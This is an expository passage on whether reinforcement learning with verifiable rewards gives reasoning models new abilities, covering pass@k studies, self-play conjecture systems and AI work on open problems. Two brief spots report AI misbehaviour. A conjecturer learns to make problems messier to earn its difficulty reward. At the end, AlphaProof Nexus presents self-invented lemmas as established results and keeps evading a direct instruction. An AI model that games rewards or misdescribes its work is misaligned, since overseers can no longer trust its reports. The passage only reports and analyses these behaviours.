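AlphaProof could learn from a checker only because earlier training had taught it to write plausible tactics. Companies train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, in a similar way. They start with a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on text but has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. They then train it with a verifier on mathematics or programming problems, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

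Trained models score much higher than their base models, but researchers disagree about why. Some think training only makes a model more likely to give answers the base model could already have given. This is the argument from deductive closure, with the base model's possible outputs in place of the consequences of the axioms. Others think trained models can solve problems their base models could not.

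### What happens when models get many attempts

One attempt per problem can't settle the question, because a model may fail on a problem that it would solve once in fifty tries. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

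1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this is 1% for a single attempt and 92% for 256 attempts. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers to each problem and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

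In one experiment, they trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
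| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose more than fourfold, yet the model could solve slightly fewer of them in 256 attempts.

The trained model also solved mostly the same problems as the base model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 with repeated sampling. The trained model solved 19, all among the 23. In programming, however, a trained model solved 20 problems from a batch of about 50, including one that its starting model had missed.

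A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The samples are small, but they suggest luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes.

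Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. They contrasted RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions from a stronger one. A distilled model scored well above its base model at every k they tested, which supports the view that novelty has to come from outside the model.

### How training loses correct answers

A correct answer that the model never samples earns no reward. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Training then makes each attempt more or less probable according to

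(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt fails, r equals the average each time, so the problem provides no training signal. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often this happens with groups of eight. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups contain no success. At 1% the figure is 92.3%, and at 0.2% it is 98.4%.

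This explains why training seldom improves rare successes, but not why it eliminates some of them. Zhou attributes the losses to the network using the same weights for every problem. Rewards on easier problems make the model more likely to use its usual approaches, which may be wrong for a harder one. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, supports this by proving that in an idealised model, where each problem has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient, no success rate falls.

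Zhou predicted that the losses would fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solved in one attempt but could usually solve given many, and the results of a study of 3,000 problems matched this prediction. Zhou then changed the training for problems on which the base model had failed all eight trial attempts. On these problems, the new method penalised the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour instead of rewarding correct answers. Across three training runs, this outperformed ordinary GRPO at k = 1 and at large k. The method protects abilities the base model already has, but Zhou doesn't claim that it adds new ones.

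### Why the base model's possible outputs are a weak limit

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability. It therefore gives some probability to every string within its length limit, including every correct proof. In this sense, training can't enable a model to write anything that was impossible before.

But the same is true of an untrained network. If it chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular 1,000-token solution about once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer, and base their argument on what models can do in 128 or 1,024 attempts. Sampling settings can rule out some strings. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, but anyone with the model can turn it off.

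How rare the right answer is matters much more. Suppose that a base model solves a problem once per million samples. The chance that 10,000 samples include a correct answer is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If a base model solves a problem once in a million samples on average, it needs about 693,000 samples for an even chance of solving it. If training raises the success rate to one in ten, seven samples give slightly better than an even chance. Training has made the problem practical to solve, even though the answer was already among the base model's possible outputs, just as a theorem is already in the closure of its axioms.

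Sampling also can't distinguish a problem that a model rarely solves from one it can't solve. If 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. A claim that a model can't solve a problem therefore needs to specify a number of attempts. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) count a question as within a model's support only if the model answers it correctly within a stated number of samples. Support defined this way is closer to reachable consequences than to deductive closure. By this measure, more questions left the models' support during training than entered it.

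### Whether the base models really overtake

Some of the crossovers in published graphs may be statistical noise. Chen Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that researchers calculate pass@k for neighbouring values of k from the same samples, so errors can push a whole stretch of the curve in one direction. Yang's test accepts a crossover only if a confidence band for the whole curve shows both a gain at a smaller k and a loss at a larger one. Of nine public models, one narrowly passed, and none passed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence.

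Failing this test is only weak evidence that no crossover exists. For one of the nine models, Yang estimates that a test using 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would reveal a crossover only 14% of the time.

Limits on answer length also distort the comparison. An attempt counts as wrong if the model reaches the limit before answering, which usually happens more often to base models. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 problems at three length limits.

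| Limit per answer | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but fails the test |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | Passes the test |

Here the short limit hid a crossover because it lowered the base model's scores more. A limit can also make a trained model look worse. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, two trained models did worse than their base model at every k up to 64, but with a limit of 8,000, the evidence did not establish that either did worse.

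Yang then compared four trained models with their starting models on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts at each problem.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

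The losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. The trained models no longer solved 2–3% of the problems that their starting models had solved, typically because they kept giving the same wrong answer. For most of these problems, giving the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from didn't help. On problems that the starting models had solved only once and the trained models still solved, success rates typically rose two- to sevenfold.

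Yang also ran controlled training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. So the effect Yue and colleagues described is real, but it is small in the best-measured cases and doesn't occur in every model.

### Training that reaches new problems

A model whose pass@k falls may still have learned to solve new problems, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them early in ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

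They think that ordinary training focuses too much on problems the model can already solve. If a model has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. On two difficult benchmarks, extending training from five passes through the problems to twenty raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

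When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They scored each wrong answer as −1. A method that uses this score directly can make the sampled wrong answers less probable, which makes all other answers more probable, including correct ones the model hasn't yet sampled. GRPO instead compares each score with the group average, so this signal disappears when every attempt fails.

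Another approach is to help the model with problems just beyond its reach. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began each round by sampling 256 answers to every training problem. They picked ten problems that the model first solved after about 32 attempts and ten that it just failed to solve in 256. A teacher model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the model learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning resumed on problems of suitable difficulty.

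After three rounds of the curriculum, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the starting models', across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the curriculum used about 60 teacher solutions per model, the result shows that a small amount of outside guidance can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but not that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

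In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can solve new problems by combining simpler skills. They used four unfamiliar algebraic systems so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. The models trained on 12,800 single-operation problems, then attempted 800 problems that combined two to five operations.

Training improved the models on these longer problems, some of which they had not solved before, because small gains at each step multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, it completes five steps with probability

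0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

At 70% accuracy per step, the probability of success is about 17%. Wang and colleagues describe the first model as scoring zero in 128 attempts, but it would succeed at least once in about 27% of such sets of attempts. The argument is stronger for longer solutions. Over 20 steps, raising accuracy from 30% to 90% per step raises the chance of success from about one in 29 billion to about one in eight.

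In the experiments, the product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some individual operations. The correlations are good evidence that making existing skills more reliable can let a model solve new problems, so the two sides of the dispute may partly be describing the same process. This explanation also fits the search-cost view, since the model could already take every step in a long solution.

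### Whether every gain has a price

Liu argues that reinforcement learning can't extend the range of problems a model can solve without a tradeoff. In Liu's theory, a model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. The probabilities of choosing each strategy add up to one, so using one more often means using another less.

Suppose strategy A solves seven of ten problems, strategy B solves the other three, and the base model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes the model use A 95% of the time, pass@1 rises to 68% but pass@8 falls to 80%. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every change that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

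A loss on one problem doesn't always produce a crossover, so Liu also assumes that the base model's hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. The theorem fails if another strategy can replace the ones in use without lowering success on any problem. In Liu's counterexample, each of three strategies is the best for one of three problems. A model that uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40% solves the problems with probabilities of 96%, 94% and 50%. Switching entirely to the third strategy changes these to 96%, 96% and 100%.

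Liu's assumption that strategies never improve matters more, and it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that training made individual steps more accurate. The theorem holds for training that only changes how often a model uses its existing methods, but it can't show that all reinforcement learning works this way.

### Where the gains of 20 released models came from

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined single-attempt accuracy instead of crossovers at large k. This October 2026 study compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their training had started. All the starting models were already reasoning models, so the study doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model straight after pretraining. It divides each change in accuracy into three parts:

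change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the change due to the model giving an answer before the token limit more or less often. Reliability is the change due to its finished answers being right more or less often. Reach is the trained model's success on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems that the trained model finished eight times and always got wrong. The subtraction allows for chance, since a model can fail eight times in a row on a problem it sometimes solves.

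With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With more tokens, the starting models closed most of this gap without training. Sixteen of the trained models started from models that nearly always finished within the limit used in training, and reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen. Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

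Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five held up as evidence that training had taken it beyond the starting model. In the larger batch of 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when Yang generated new answers, nine differed only in the form of the answer, and three were genuine.

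Yang also looked for the steps that made the trained models' answers right, using problems that their starting models solved in one to four of eight attempts. A language model that wasn't told which model had written each answer identified 26 decisive steps. All 26 also appeared in the starting models' answers. In 17 cases, the starting model had stated the step in a wrong answer but failed to carry it through.

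This is stronger evidence against new abilities than the crossovers. If training often raised success rates from one in a million to one in ten, many of those gains would show up as reach within eight attempts. The main set of 300 physics problems could have hidden some gains, because Yang selected problems that another model could sometimes solve. But on 671 physics problems not selected this way, reach was still no more than 1.8 points. The highest figure came from competition mathematics, which the models had trained on.

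The result also raises doubts about how well guidance works outside Cai and colleagues' experiments. During training, two of the 20 models, QuestA and KnowRL, received hints or knowledge they lacked, but their reach was at most 1.8 points.

### Small public models and the frontier

Eighteen of the 20 models in the October study had seven billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently. In Chen Yang's cleanest comparison, the two 1.5-billion-parameter models had crossovers and the two seven-billion-parameter models did not. Shan Yang found slightly more reach on physics in models with at least seven billion parameters (0.9 to 1.3 points) than in smaller ones (−0.7 to 0.7). But the largest model's figure fell from 1.3 to 0.4 when a more flexible judge assessed the answers, so this is weak evidence that size matters.

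*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test, which applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a short period of discovery followed by a long period in which the model became more reliable at what it could already do. If this is typical, studies that compare only the start and end of training may miss the early gains, especially if later training reverses them.

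Scale also affected accuracy. The trillion-parameter model scored 89% on the 2024 AIME and 83% on the 2025 AIME after 3,600 training steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model scored 72% and 64% after 5,200 steps of the same training. Tang and colleagues still call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound", because they think reinforcement learning can't invent a concept or proof technique missing from that knowledge. They measured success on competition problems and didn't look for new concepts, so their experiments don't test this directly.

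Most of these studies also used a narrow form of training, in which a model answers a competition problem in one go and a verifier checks the final answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment, might take models beyond this limit. Researchers can also train for pass@k directly, as Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) do in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*.

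Frontier models proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026, but a finished proof doesn't show how much of the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a long search. Finding out would require giving the base model the same problem and a comparable amount of computing. Even that test would probably miss a proof that the base model would write only once in a billion attempts.

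## Whether a system can set its own problems and find its own concepts

Most reasoning models practise on problems that people wrote or collected. People need to build a verifier such as Lean only once, but an improving learner keeps needing harder problems, and often new lemmas and definitions to solve them. If people must supply these, the learner can't get far ahead of them, however well it searches. Several research groups have therefore built systems that write their own problems.

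### Why true statements are not enough

A program that sets its own problems needs a way to judge whether a statement is interesting as well as whether it is true, because it can produce trivial truths without end. If A is a theorem, so is "A or B" for any statement B. From 2 + 1 = 3 it can derive 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, then 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3, and so on. Asking for difficult statements doesn't help much, because a claim about the product of two enormous numbers can take a lot of work to prove and still yield nothing beyond multiplication.

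Early programs judged their ideas by standards that people had written. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Automated Mathematician, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s. The program arrived at the idea of prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique prime factorisation. It judged its ideas by built-in principles and numerical evidence and didn't try to prove them. Another program, Graffiti, made conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines). According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), it tested them by searching a database of graphs for counterexamples.

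Every step of a formal proof establishes a statement, so a large library contains millions of them, but people name and reuse only a tiny fraction. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) used a program to estimate how useful the unnamed statements would be. Automatic provers did significantly better on new conjectures when they could also use the ones it rated highest. The program had found useful lemmas that people had passed over, though only within existing libraries.

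Language models trained on human mathematics still produce many trivial statements. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a system that generated 10,950 valid conjectures from 40 files of mathlib, of which 3,776 counted as non-trivial.

### Minimo, which starts from axioms alone

Poesia and colleagues built Minimo to learn mathematics without any human examples. It starts with a language model with random weights and the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The same model writes conjectures and guides the search for proofs.

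A random network would almost never write a meaningful statement, so Minimo restricts its choices. At each point, a program works out which symbols could continue a grammatical statement, and the network chooses among them. For proofs, the network chooses from a finite list of legal steps supplied by the proof system, whereas AlphaProof's network has to write each step from scratch.

Each round begins with 200 conjectures. Minimo searches for a proof of each, examining up to 1,000 steps. It rates a proof as more difficult the lower the probability the current network assigns to its steps. It labels the 10% of conjectures with the least probable proofs "hard", the 50% with the most probable "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network then trains on the proofs and the labelled conjectures, so that Minimo can use it to generate hard conjectures in the next round.

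At first Minimo can prove only 10–20% of the conjectures. To learn from the failures, it looks for other statements the search proved. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo then treats as if it had been the goal. Without this relabelling, the conjectures became too easy as training went on.

After five rounds, Minimo was proving longer theorems of its own in all three subjects.

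| Subject | Average proof, early and late in training | Longest proof, first and last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 steps | 5 → 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 steps | 4 → 7 steps |
| Group theory | 2.67 → 5 steps | 4 → 9 steps |

It also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen and it hadn't trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version proved that adding m to the number after n gives the number after n + m, which requires induction on m.

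The harder conjectures were mostly just more complicated. In group theory, where e is the element that leaves others unchanged, an early conjecture was e = e. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Both sides of the second equation equal e. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo can't store a theorem as a lemma or introduce a definition, so every proof starts again from the axioms. But with a larger library, listing every legal step would become too slow.

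Later systems let the library grow. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model can use its earlier theorems as lemmas in new proofs. But that loop depends on a pretrained model.

### Conjectures that the prover can barely prove

The Self-play Theorem Prover (Dong and Ma, 2025, *STP*) starts with much more human material. Its main version began from a language model already trained on Lean proofs, and it practised on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary language.

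The conjecturer receives a theorem the prover has already proved, its proof, and a lemma from that proof. It writes a related statement, and the prover makes 32 attempts to prove it. A conjecture becomes a training example for the conjecturer only if between one and eight attempts succeed and the proof uses the lemma. Dong and Ma also discard the 20% of these conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their statements, since a long statement with a short proof is often cluttered. They give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook, which keeps the system from settling on one topic.

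One starting theorem was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. The conjecturer generalized this to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. It also conjectured that a certain remainder is at most 1, although the theorem it started from in that case implies that the remainder is 0.

The conjectures gave the prover practice that the original problems no longer could. In a second experiment, which used the proof checker Isabelle, Dong and Ma examined the prover when it had solved 11.4% of the dataset. Of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements, 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000, but the prover could prove at least 47% of the generated conjectures.

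In Lean, the system ran for 48 rounds and generated 3.6 million conjectures. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result was about 13%. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 had no proof, sometimes because the original problem in ordinary language had left out an assumption. They estimate that a perfect prover would score between 39% and 69%.

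Longer training exposed a weakness in rewarding difficulty. A conjecturer can make a statement harder by making it messier, and over many rounds it learns to do so. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, added a third role, the Guide, a language model that scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target problem. The conjecturer's reward is

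(1 − s) × g

where s is the share of the prover's attempts that succeed and g is the Guide's score. The first factor becomes zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the generated problems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". With it, the share stayed close to that in the target problems.

Bailey and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter prover for 200 rounds on 3,323 target problems. It solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter version did, but it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem, while the larger model made four. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison. From curves fitted to the results, Bailey and colleagues estimate that self-play with the Guide would eventually reach a solve rate 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement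 learning would.

The Guide's standard of quality came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run, identified flaws and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws.

### Programming tasks with no collected problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced mathematical conjectures with small Python programs. Their system began with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and even that was optional. A language model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of the three produces a task:

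- In deduction, the model predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that makes the program give a certain output.
- In induction, it writes a program from a short description and half of a set of examples, and Python tests the program on the other half.

The same model writes and solves the tasks. Its reward for writing a task is 1 minus the average success rate on that task, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

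Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The seven-billion-parameter coder averaged 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on human problems. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't need a collection of human problems. But all four models had already been trained on huge amounts of human text and code, and that earlier training mattered a great deal. Llama gained far less than the Qwen models and did slightly better when trained on human problems instead.

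The models' mathematics scores rose although they practised only on code, which suggests that training partly brought out skills they already had. Zhao and colleagues scored only one answer per problem, so their results can't show whether the models learned to solve problems they couldn't have solved before, even with repeated attempts. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model appeared to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger Qwen models kept improving.

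R-Zero, a later system, does without Python. Its solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the question writer earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. This reward is highest when half the answers agree. However, a vote isn't an independent check. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, it trains itself to make that mistake more often.

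### When self-made data stops teaching

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tried to measure when a self-play loop runs out of useful material. They used epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and took their tasks from the *Absolute Zero* design.

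In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, several models wrote tasks and models of different sizes learned from them. More capable models wrote tasks with higher epiplexity, and induction tasks had much more of it than the other two kinds. As the learners got larger, the measured epiplexity rose and then fell. The researchers think the largest learners memorised the data instead of learning patterns in it.

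The second experiment tracked the data over repeated rounds of self-play. Epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily, the solver got worse, and the tasks became more alike. Liu and colleagues conclude that a loop can keep improving only if the learnable information in its data increases from round to round. That condition seems stronger than necessary, since a model could keep learning from data that offered the same amount of new structure each round. They also acknowledge that a model may learn structure that doesn't help with the task.

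The paper proposes three remedies: improving the problem writer and the verifier along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or more time to think, and having the system look for outside documents to build problems from. Only the third brings in new facts. The experiments were small and diagnostic, so they don't show that combining the three would work.

A simpler measure gave early warning of the decline in the 15-round R-Zero experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then compared how well it predicted the next round's:

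gain = average error on the new data − average error on the old data

The gain fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before accuracy began to decline. They use a gain of zero as the signal to stop, and also give more weight to examples that the small model predicts badly. But random text is also hard to predict, so a high gain doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn.

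### Interest as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a general definition of interest that avoids this problem. Suppose that a learner needs L₁ bits to describe everything it has observed, then discovers a pattern that reduces this to L₂. The observations were interesting to the extent of

L₁ − L₂

Coin tosses are boring to a learner because no pattern shortens their description, and so is a familiar pattern, because the learner has already used it to shorten its description of the data. When deciding what to study next, the learner can't know in advance how much each activity will shorten its descriptions, so it has to choose the one with the highest expected progress. Rewarding a system for setting problems that a prover can barely solve is a crude version of this.

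One way to value a lemma is by how much it compresses proofs. Suppose a lemma takes 200 symbols to state and prove, and each use replaces 60 symbols of argument with 10. Then n uses save 50n − 200 symbols, so the lemma breaks even after four uses and saves 4,800 symbols after a hundred. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin extended this idea to whole theories, suggesting that a good body of theorems has a short description but allows many provable statements to be derived in a few steps. But most provable statements are pointless, so somebody still has to decide which ones should have short derivations.

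*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested several measures against the theorems mathematicians single out. The study used three signs that a theorem in mathlib had been singled out: its file's documentation lists it as a main result, it appears on a list such as one of 100 famous theorems, or it has a name. Gangloff calculated how often each measure ranked a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

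| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Later use in other proofs | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| All features known once the proof exists | 78% | 83% | 83% |

The measure in the first row resembles compression, because a short statement with a long proof saves a lot of work. It has some predictive value, but no single measure did as well as the combination. Adding later use to the combination made almost no difference, so a system wouldn't have to wait to see which theorems turn out to be useful. Tastes were also largely shared, since a single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive signal for all three signs of interest.

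These results are encouraging for efforts to automate mathematical taste, but the test was easier than the task a conjecturer faces. People had already judged every theorem in mathlib worth including, even those they didn't single out. A measure that ranks those theorems well might still fail to reject a strange statement like Minimo's about e.

Choosing definitions raises the same difficulty, and fewer systems attempt it. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents FERMAT, a setting in which programs can form new concepts as well as conjectures. Its EvoAbstract method uses a language model to develop measures of interestingness. In elementary number theory and finite fields, programs using these measures discovered significantly more worthwhile concepts than programs using formulas written by people. The concepts came from well-studied subjects that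 the language model's training data probably covered.

### A limit in principle or another search cost

A program could in principle reach every mathematical problem and concept by listing all possible statements and definitions, so people don't have to supply them. The difficulty is finding the useful ones among so many.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which this search can keep going. They model theorems as points in a network and link those that any prover of a given type would find about equally hard. The main condition is that every finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it, in proportion to its size. If this holds and training generalises well enough, a conjecturer that only moves at random along the links is enough for the prover's stock of theorems to grow exponentially. At 10% growth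 a round, for example, the stock would be almost 14,000 times larger after 100 rounds.

Nobody has shown that real mathematics meets these conditions for real provers. Chen and Li also point out that the new theorems might all be increasingly complicated sums. They therefore propose choosing conjectures that bring the prover within a few steps of as many different theorems as possible.

The experiments don't settle how much of this a system could do without human text, because most of them start from a pretrained model.

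| System | Starting model | Problems that people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Random weights | None |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | Pretrained | About 89,000 statements |
| Self-play with a Guide | Pretrained | 3,323 statements |
| *Absolute Zero* | Pretrained | None, apart from one trivial example |

Minimo is the only one of the four that began without human text, and its proofs reached only about ten steps. That is much weaker evidence than AlphaZero provides for games. But Minimo ran for only five rounds and couldn't store lemmas, so its results don't establish a limit either. The other systems show that a pretrained model can write useful problems for itself, at least for a while. Its ability to judge what makes a good problem presumably comes in part from the human mathematics in its training data.

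Whether a system's taste has to come from people depends on what the taste is for. If a good lemma is one that shortens many other proofs, a program can identify good lemmas by computation, and the obstacle is search cost. AlphaZero formed concepts by computation, and grandmasters later studied them. But which theorems mathematicians will care about depends partly on the mathematicians, and can't be derived from any set of axioms. A system designed to find those theorems has to use evidence of mathematicians' preferences from what they have written or chosen, as Gangloff's measures do.

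## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

Open problems are a more direct test than competition problems, because there was no known proof for a model to have seen in training. In 2026 AI systems proved many statements that had always followed from the standard axioms of mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. People still chose nearly all the problems, and their other contributions varied widely.

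### AlphaProof Nexus

An online catalogue lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted the 353 that already had Lean versions and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each, as Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The solved problems include two parts each of problems 12 and 741, and variants of two other problems.

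The basic agent is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that edits a Lean file. The file starts with the statement of the problem and the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. The model plans in ordinary language, changes the file and receives Lean's error messages. It can add its own definitions and lemmas and leave placeholders in their proofs for later. If any placeholders remain at the end of a session, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. Separate copies of the model do this until one completes a proof.

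The full agent can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps, and its copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can't measure how promising unfinished proofs are, so a cheaper model ranks them, seven at a time, by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts the rankings to Elo ratings and chooses what to work on next with a formula like AlphaZero's, which favours proofs with high ratings or few previous attempts.

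These additions mattered less than Tsoukalas and colleagues had expected. When they later ran the basic agent on the nine problems, it solved all of them. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none, and neither did the basic agent with smaller language models. The axioms and the checker were the same in every case, so the difference came from how well the model guided the search. However, the comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it can't show which agent would have solved more of the 353.

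On problems it failed to solve, the full agent often put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and left a placeholder for the lemma's proof. Telling it not to do this didn't help. Sometimes it relied on lemmas it had made up but described as established results. Neither habit could produce a false solution, because a finished proof can't contain placeholders.

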